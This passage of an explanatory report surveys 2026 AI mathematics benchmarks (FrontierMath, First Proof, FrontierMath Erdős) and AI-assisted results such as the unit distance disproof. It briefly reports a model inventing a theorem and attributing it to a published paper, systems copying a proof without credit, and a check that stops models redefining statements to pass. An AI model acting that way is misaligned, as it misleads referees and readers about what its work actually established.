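With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have been expected to score about 60 per cent. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it did more than guess. But the test cannot reliably rank the models, and it could easily miss a real five-point improvement from one model to the next. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take more than 1,000 independent pairs, and the existing pairs are not independent because they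 draw on just 50 proposals.

The gap between models and people is better supported than any ranking of the models, but the gap depends on how the people worked. Before their discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that the models had no comparable discussion, and a researcher behind the test conceded that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of people who had talked. Another reader estimated that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

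Some of the models' errors also came from misunderstanding the task. When two proposals answered the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each did so, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose marks, and only carrying out the research could show whose choices were right.

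*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did measure outcomes, and its result was very different. It gave models and 24 human experts the same kinds of AI research problem, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

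In *TasteVal*, the problem was already chosen, and every experiment quickly produced a score that the model could use to plan the next one. In *TASTE*, the model had to judge a whole project in advance. The tests also used different models, so they cannot show why their results differed, but the difference is what one would expect if fast feedback matters a great deal. If it does, AI could speed up a research project considerably before it is any good at deciding which project to start.

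*IdeaTaste* (2026) examined that earlier decision on a much larger scale. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the worst ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared, so there was little sign that the models had spotted something people had missed.

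## Research-level test problems whose answers are known

A research-level test problem is hard even for specialists in its field, but at least one of them has already solved it. That removes some of the obstacles on Liu's list, since a solution exists and is probably not very long. Often the solver is also given the theorem and only has to prove it.

Research-level problems with known answers lie between olympiad problems and research. Solving them requires knowledge that hardly any school student has, but not the judgement to decide what is worth proving. Of the two best-known tests of this kind, FrontierMath uses a program to check a final answer, while First Proof has mathematicians referee a complete proof.

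### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians write and vet the FrontierMath problems, which now number 338. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. All but twelve are private. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* classifies only the 43 problems in Tier 4 as research-level.

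In Epoch AI's standard set-up, a test goes like this:

1. The model receives one problem. It can reason at length and run Python programs of up to 30 seconds each.
2. It has a budget of a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer.
3. It submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number and sometimes an algebraic expression.
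4. A program compares this with the stored answer and gives one point or none.

Checking answers this way lets Epoch AI test every new model on hundreds of problems without having mathematicians read its answers. But it excludes most of what mathematicians prove. A theorem that all objects of some kind share a property contains no number to check, so whoever writes the problem has to find a calculation that seems to require the theory behind the theorem. The model is graded only on the answer, whether or not it developed that theory.

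Models can rarely get these answers by blind guessing. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that it had misstated one of the public problems, and that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, the twelve-digit number 281,718,171,540. But a model can sometimes reach such a number without a full solution, by computing small cases, finding a formula that fits them and applying it to the large case. If the formula happens to be right, the program gives full credit, whereas an olympiad marker would want a proof.

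An overlooked paper can also reduce the work a problem requires. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended reasoning. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web because the problems are private and looking up papers is allowed. Finding a forgotten paper is a useful research skill, but the problem's author had meant to test a different one.

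### Who paid for it and who can see the problems

OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In the original version, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It could also see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest.

OpenAI's models did worse on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see than on the rest, although they should have done better if they had learned that material. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the ones it couldn't. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 18 and 50 per cent. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems where OpenAI had the solutions, solving 52 per cent of them and 42 per cent of the others. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was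 statistically significant.

These comparisons make large-scale leakage unlikely, though a small advantage could easily go undetected in samples of 28 and 20 problems. A company that has seen hundreds of the problems also knows what kind of question to train for, and the comparisons can't detect that benefit because it would help on the held-out problems too.

### The scores and the revision of June 2026

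Tier 4 scores rose from almost nothing to almost everything in fourteen months.

| Model | Version of the test | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Original | 2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | 98% |

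The scores on the original version are now only of historical interest. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's tests, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last figure more exactly as 97.6 per cent. That corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems now in Tier 4, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

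Part of the jump from 38 to 75 per cent is due to changes in the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June it had corrected 135 problems and removed twelve, together 42 per cent of the original 350. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven.

When the stored answer is wrong or the question is misstated, a model that reasons correctly gets no point. If all 19 faults in Tier 4 had been of this kind and in the private set, only 29 of the 48 private problems would have been answerable, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score for its 18 solutions would have been 62 per cent instead of 38. That is an extreme case, since some faulty problems may still have had the right stored answer. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections generally raised scores but left the ranking of models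 largely unchanged. The old scores were therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how far they were from a perfect score.

In October 2025, before the review, Epoch AI found that 57 per cent of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once by some model, according to its list of publications, *AI in math*. It estimated that less than 70 per cent were within reach of the models of the day. The review found only 58 per cent of the problems free of errors, so many of those that seemed out of reach may have been faulty.

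Two smaller problems probably also made the early scores somewhat too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records connection errors on eight of Grok 4's 48 problems, which generally counted as wrong answers. Models also kept running out of tokens, so Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, but it reran only a selection of recent models.

### First Proof

First Proof tests proof writing, a part of research that FrontierMath leaves out. Its problems are statements, often lemmas, that mathematicians had proved in their own work but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted the first batch of ten in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the problems with any system for a week. The organisers set no rules and gave no grades.

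The batch mainly showed what to avoid in such a test. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much the AI had done alone. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the work was a "fast sprint" without proper controls.

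For the second batch the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been online. They also wrote down in advance what was new in the proof and how long it had taken them.
2. They tried the problems on several strong models, under an agreement that the providers would keep no data. The organisers dropped two problems that followed quickly from published results. None of these models solved any of the ten that remained.
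3. Between 28 May and 1 June, four systems each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no help from people.
4. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 submissions double-blind, two or three to each. They knew the systems only by random animal names.
5. The editors turned the reports into one verdict per submission: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

The first two verdicts counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the result. Referees could not grade a correct proof below minor revisions, even if it was badly written or credited its sources poorly. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

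Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission, and 17 of the 39 submissions passed. Three of the four systems were academic harnesses, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
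| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the plain model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil did better, solving two problems that no other system solved. It lost its chance at problem 6, which the plain model solved, when OpenAI's servers failed. Momus also had technical faults, so its result probably understates its ability.

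Tao singles out this batch because most other evidence about AI in mathematics suffers from reporting bias, since companies announce their successes but not their failures or the number of attempts. He was not a disinterested observer, as he was one of the principal investigators behind the UCLA harness, but his point holds because the organisers published every submission, including those that referees rejected. First Proof used unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, and the contributors promised not to work for AI companies in the meantime.

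### Which proofs the systems found

If AI progress meant handling increasingly long tasks, the problems that took people longest should have been hardest for the systems. The authors recorded how long they had needed for five of the ten problems.

| Problem | Time the authors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
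| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The order does not hold after the first two rows. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave an essentially flawless proof of problem 6 for $11, though two mathematicians had worked on it over several months. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which Larry Guth had solved in perhaps three or four days of actual work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the result it had to prove, attributed the theorem to one of Guth's papers and deduced the result from it.

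Five problems are too few to establish a pattern, but familiarity seems to matter at least as much as length. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for nearly fifty years until he solved it. Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting his published proof. They kept his terminology, and two also kept the labels on his diagrams without acknowledging the source of the argument. The organisers wrote that this would count as plagiarism in a human author.

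The systems could also do more than translate. Problem 5 was to prove that a certain randomly driven equation settles into at most one long-run pattern of behaviour. Standard methods fail because one term in the equation is too irregular. ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the authors' own and included a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees judged it essentially flawless.

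Problem 3 came close to being an open problem. Some coins each show heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. This condition fails for p = 0.4. With three coins of weight one third, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two show heads, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

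The contributors had only a partial answer, a proof of the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ that linked it to a conjecture almost forty years old. ProofCouncil missed the link, so it didn't find their result, but it proved the inequality for other values of p, including a family that appears to be new. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer, which a program comparing it with a stored answer could not have done.

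### What an answer check would have missed

Four of the ten problems state the result and ask for a proof, and four can be answered yes or no. One asks for a range of probabilities and one asks for a combinatorial description of certain coefficients, so none of the ten has a single number as its answer.

Problem 8 shows why checking only the answer is unreliable. It asks whether a certain symmetry of a matroid, an abstract structure that generalises linear independence, extends to a larger space. The answer is yes, which a random guess would get right half the time. Three systems argued for yes, and a program checking answers would have given all three a point. The referees passed none of them. One proof replaced the crucial step with a vague paragraph about standard arguments, and another relied on a claim that its citations did not contain and that the referees thought would take substantial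 work to prove.

The systems commonly wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the difficult ones. Referees also found missing or wrong references in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten submissions. A model with these faults can be more useful to a specialist who knows where the difficult step is than to a reader who has to trust it. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* similarly called language models useful but deeply flawed research assistants.

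Refereeing takes thirty experts to mark ten problems. Other tests make different compromises. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes LemmaBench, which gets a steady supply of new material by turning lemmas from recent preprints into self-contained statements. It also describes a set of 100 questions with unique answers from 49 mathematicians. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), IMProofBench still requires complete proofs and human grading, and lets models use web search and algebra software.

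First Proof could not test research as a whole, even with perfect refereeing, because its organisers had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can find good conjectures and definitions.

### The third batch

First Proof released its third batch on 14 October 2026, with ten problems whose human solutions ran to at most twelve pages. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 counted as a pass, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven and MerLean four. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, passed three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, passed none.

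The negative scores gave systems a reason to hold back doubtful proofs, since referees have to spend time checking even worthless ones. Siege submitted nothing for five problems and scored zero on each. Jiang and colleagues point out that readability was separate from correctness, since only four of ProofCouncil's submissions got full marks for exposition. They also warn against adding the two batches together, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is good evidence that it improved, but it doesn't measure by how much.

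### Whether olympiad scores predicted the later results

AI systems reached olympiad gold in July 2025, when Grok 4 could solve only one of 48 Tier 4 problems. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent on Tier 4, and the four systems in First Proof had together solved seven of its ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 that September. A forecaster who took the gold medal as a sign that AI would solve research-level test problems next would have been right about a year in advance.

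The order is less clear if the milestone is a perfect olympiad score, which came only in July 2026, after the second batch of First Proof. This is partly because the IMO takes place once a year, so a system that could have scored 42 in February had no new exam to take. The order also fits Epoch AI's remark that people and AI systems find different problems hard. A hard olympiad problem requires an idea that depends little on prior knowledge, whereas a model can sometimes solve a research-level problem by connecting results it has read.

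This sequence is a single case and doesn't show that olympiad training produced the later results. The systems that won gold were unreleased, while the early FrontierMath scores came from public models, which also did badly on olympiad proofs at the time. However, OpenAI described its First Proof work as building on its olympiad model, so there was some continuity.

Systems still scored differently on the later tests after several had reached 42 points at the olympiad. In OpenAI's comparison, Tier 4 scores ranged from 73 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and the number of passes on the third batch of First Proof ranged from zero to nine.

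FrontierMath scores were also an imperfect predictor of First Proof results. GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten problems in the third batch. If it had been as reliable there as on Tier 4, it would have passed seven or fewer only about once in 700 attempts. This suggests a real difference between finding an answer and writing a proof that a referee accepts, or between the problems in the two tests. GPT-6 Astra did even worse on unsolved problems, scoring 3 per cent on the 68 that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose for *FrontierMath Erdős* because of their interest and difficulty.

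## Unsolved problems as a test

When the test began, nobody had solved any of the 68 problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, whereas those in First Proof and FrontierMath's numbered tiers already had solutions. A model can't have memorised a complete solution to an open problem. Solving one is also research, so there is less need to argue about whether success on the test would carry over to other research.

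Solutions to unsolved problems are difficult to grade because there is no stored answer or known proof to compare them with. Somebody has to judge each new argument, and finding expert referees for every new model would be very expensive. Test designers can avoid this by asking only for objects that a computer can check or by requiring proofs in a formal language.

### Objects that are hard to find and easy to check

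A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Until August 2026, nobody had found one with 668 rows. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill a grid of that size, too many to try, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost at once by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Adamczewski and Bloom use the term "generator–verifier gap" for this difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it.

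They describe two benchmarks that rely on it. Each of HorizonMath's 101 problems requires finding a better solution to an optimisation problem, an object not known to exist, or a closed form. A closed form is an exact formula for a number that mathematicians otherwise know only as a string of digits. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to 1.6449…, which Euler identified as π²/6.

HorizonMath accepts a closed form if it matches the target number to high precision. A model could cheat by typing in the digits or having a program compute them, so a second language model screens the answers. A match can also be a coincidence. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places but is not one. HorizonMath therefore describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven".

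The other benchmark is FrontierMath Open Problems, for which mathematicians contribute problems from their own fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot version with 14 problems in early 2026, and the collection grew to 50 in July. Each has its own verifier. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems into four tiers:

- A moderately interesting problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
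- A solid result is one that a strong researcher would be happy to produce as typical work.
- A major advance would get the attention of most people in a broad area such as number theory.
- A breakthrough would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Some of the problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. The verifier can't check every number, so it runs the model's program on selected numbers for which nobody knows a construction and a search would take too long. Success is strong evidence of a general method but doesn't prove one exists.

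A verifier also can't confirm that an object does not exist. Epoch AI guesses that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind. It doesn't give models percentage scores, because it retires each problem once someone solves it. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a given importance, but it is not designed to rank models. It also leaves out most of mathematics, where the goal is to prove a general statement. AI may be unusually good at the kind of problem the benchmark includes.

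### What counts as solved

Epoch AI said in advance that it would discount a solution if a person had done the conceptual part, if an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, if a huge computer search had replaced mathematical insight, or if the verifier had accepted something weaker than the contributor intended. The first solutions raised some of these doubts and some new ones.

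In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of groups drawn from a set of points. For any selection of groups, one can count the points that lie in exactly one of them. With three points and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, this count is never above two. The goal is to use as many points as possible, each in at least one group, while keeping the count at or below n for every selection. The known formula gives 43 points for n = 15, and the task was to beat this formula by a constant factor.

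Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that Will Brian, who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution and called it exciting. He had wondered about the same approach, but it had seemed hard to work out. GPT-5.4 Pro also wrote up a general argument, and *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* gives a formal version.

A reader of Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* compared the model to Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. Epoch AI's own tests resolve most of this objection. In its standard harness, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem in two of four attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in one. Three other models, including GPT-5.2, failed all four attempts, though a model with a one-in-four chance of success would also do so about 32 per cent of the time.

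In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough, whatever the quality of the solution. Brian and Paul Larson had published the conjecture in 2019, so it would have failed the ten-year requirement anyway. The solution was still new mathematics that Brian wanted to publish, but it should count for less as a sign of progress, even if removing a problem after AI has solved it looks like moving the goalposts.

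The solution to the problem of the Mathieu group M23 raised the question of who had solved it. A polynomial's symmetries are the ways of rearranging its roots that preserve all the rational relations between them. A typical polynomial of degree 23 allows all 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements. The problem was to find one that allows only the 10,200,960 in M23, which was the only one of the 26 sporadic groups still without a suitable polynomial. In *Inverse Galois*, Epoch AI rated finding one a major advance and guessed that an expert would need three to twelve months.

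Six mathematicians started on the problem at a workshop on AI and number theory in late May and finished their paper, *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), in early August. They narrowed the search to seven geometric candidates and computed them numerically with an existing program. One had the rational form they needed, which they call miraculous and cannot explain. They used three AI models to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out approaches and devise computational strategies. They wrote the paper themselves and verified the final results without AI.

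At the time, Epoch AI credited AI only if it had unambiguously contributed the core ideas. One of the six was quoted as saying that it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. On 11 August, Epoch AI marked M23 as solved by humans.

The next day it provisionally marked the 668-row Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a team of three people and Claude. Both verdicts rested mainly on what the solvers said about their own work, and an AI company has more reason than a group of academics to credit its model. In *New Hadamard matrices*, a mathematician guesses that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model and a lot of computation, with a harness that kept improving near-misses until one was exact. If so, Epoch AI's warning about computer searches would apply at least in part.

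In September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously, and applied it to several earlier solutions. For a simple count of human and AI solutions, it suggests grouping these with the AI ones. The old rule grouped them with the human ones, so the number of problems "solved by AI" can rise even if no new problems are solved.

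In July Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers could not reliably recognise correct solutions. One of the problems, about how easily a knot can be untied, had been an example of a breakthrough in the pilot.

### Demanding a proof or a disproof

FrontierMath Erdős requires a formal proof, so it doesn't need special verifiers. The problems come from a website where Thomas Bloom catalogues questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom had criticised the use of these questions to measure AI progress because many were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar methods. For the benchmark, he chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult, drawn from 65 of the 652 numbered problems still open in August 2026. If a human solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

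Each attempt works like this:

1. The model receives a conjecture written in Lean. Google's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the statements, and AI translated the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.
2. It has $300 of computation and 72 hours. It can use algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023, but has no network access.
3. It submits a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.
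4. A program called Comparator checks the proof in a separate environment, accepting only the standard axioms and exactly the original statement.

Comparator prevents a model from changing a definition so that a hard conjecture becomes trivially true. Allowing disproofs lets a model succeed even when a conjecture is false, whereas a search for an object that doesn't exist can never succeed.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further runs of GPT-6 Astra with larger budgets and different set-ups brought its total to five.

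| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
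| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. The subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} all have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any set of n positive integers with this property, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fraction, there is a large set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. It first did so during the official run, but the result didn't count towards its score because it cost $405.

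The repeated attempts show that the chance of success varies by problem, rather than being 3 per cent for each. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. Extra spending brought diminishing returns. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per conjecture resolved, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five resolved.

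In July, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic scored full marks on the olympiad paper in Das's informal test. Within about two months, four of the five models tested from those companies solved none of Bloom's problems, so a near-perfect olympiad score was not enough under these conditions. But by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI, many of them from a single OpenAI release that month. That 25 per cent isn't comparable with the earlier 3 per cent, because the benchmark's limits on money, time and human help did not apply.

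### Five faults in announced results

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the benchmark to remedy five faults in the evidence from companies' announcements. They took the first four from Tao's 2026 lecture. OpenAI's releases in August and October 2026 show how far a company can correct these faults by disclosing more.

The first concern is unreported failures. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results". Simon Willison pointed out in *1st August 2026* (2026) that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems and obtained 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6 per cent of the problems attempted.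 An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent. Such rates mean little unless outsiders know which problems the company chose. Bloom's list, by contrast, was fixed before the test, and the benchmark includes every failure.

Reported costs can also mislead. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. This average covers only the successes. If the failed attempts took equally long, each of the 372 results required about 32 hours. An average also hides expensive exceptions, and OpenAI acknowledged that its result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

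Human guidance is harder for outsiders to measure. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so readers can't check whether the other prompts contained a useful hint. In FrontierMath Erdős, every model works alone in the same public harness.

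Contamination is the only fault that has to be fixed through the choice of problems rather than the testing procedure. An open problem has no complete solution to copy, but a model may still combine published results in a way that requires little new thought. Once a problem is solved, its solution will also enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom plan to drop problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will tend to be harder, so scores on the shorter list can't be compared with scores on the original.

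The last fault is that the test doesn't compare models. After OpenAI announced its unit distance result, Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos could solve the same problem with a "cute, simple proof", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. The first company to announce a result may therefore not have the only model capable of it.

Giving models the same problems helps in comparing them, but a score of two to zero is weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, one model would solve both about half the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation here because GPT-6 Astra solved those two problems in all ten of its attempts, and every other model failed at both.

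### Why a low score may understate ability

A model can find a correct argument and still score zero because it can't write the argument in Lean within the budget. For the unit distance problem, the proof in ordinary language was 18 pages, while a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The 18-page proof could cite a deep theorem in a sentence, but Lean's mathematical library did not contain that theorem, so the Lean version had to prove it from scratch.

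The $300 limit has to cover both finding the argument and formalising it. This favours problems with elementary proofs, which need little beyond what the library already contains. The two problems that GPT-6 Astra solved within the limit do have elementary proofs, but that might only be because such proofs are easier to find. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's seven passes in the third batch, which accepted ordinary prose, came from a run that cost only $36. Those problems were already known to have short solutions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from Lean.

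The requirement also rules out some valuable partial results. A model might show that one of Bloom's conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Mathematicians would often consider that enough for now, because it would explain why nobody could prove Bloom's conjecture. Comparator would still reject the result because it neither proves nor disproves the original statement.

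## New mathematics produced with AI in 2026

In January 2026, AI solved only minor open problems. By December, it had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled several other famous questions. How much these results show about research capability depends on who chose the questions, how much people helped, and how often the same systems failed.

### The minor Erdős problems

The first results came from Thomas Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems, which listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. However, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had found already published solutions to ten problems that the catalogue did not mark as solved.

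In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several more, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised them in Lean. Liu describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 had already appeared on the test China used to select its 2012 olympiad team. Others, such as problem 728, were open but were solved with known methods.

At about this time, Google DeepMind tested its research agent Aletheia, which writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 conjectures that the catalogue listed as open. Human experts evaluated the promising answers. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study classed 13 conjectures as addressed. Solutions to eight of them were already in the literature. Aletheia seemed to have found new solutions to the other five on its own, though Liu counts four. The success rate was therefore 1.9 per cent, or 0.7 per cent counting only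 the five new solutions.

### The unit distance conjecture

The first famous problem was solved in May. It was Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n¹⁺ᵋ for any fixed ε above zero. Erdős later offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

OpenAI (2026) found the disproof while testing an unreleased general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the argument and published a simpler version, which works roughly like this:

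1. Start with Erdős's own arrangement, a square grid. With a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has eight neighbours at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into 16 unit distances.
2. Treat the grid points as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes then have two factors that mirror each other, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, but it also requires a much larger grid. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.
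3. Keep one prime and enlarge the number system instead, by adding numbers such as √5 and √13. The prime 101 has one pair of factors in the original system, 10 + i and 10 − i, but in larger systems it can split into f pairs, with f as large as one likes. If each pair contributes k factors in any mixture, there are (k + 1)ᶠ combinations.
4. Turn the combinations into steps of length 1 by dividing numbers by their mirror images. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².
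5. Limit the losses. In larger systems the numbers are more spread out, and some combinations of factors don't correspond to a number at all. An established part of algebraic number theory, Golod–Shafarevich theory, supplies an endless sequence of systems in which these losses stay below Cᶠ for some fixed C. A large enough k outweighs them.
6. Place the numbers in a space with f complex coordinates, take those in a bounded region and keep one coordinate of each. This gives at most Aᶠ points in the plane with an average of at least Bᶠ unit neighbours each, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1.

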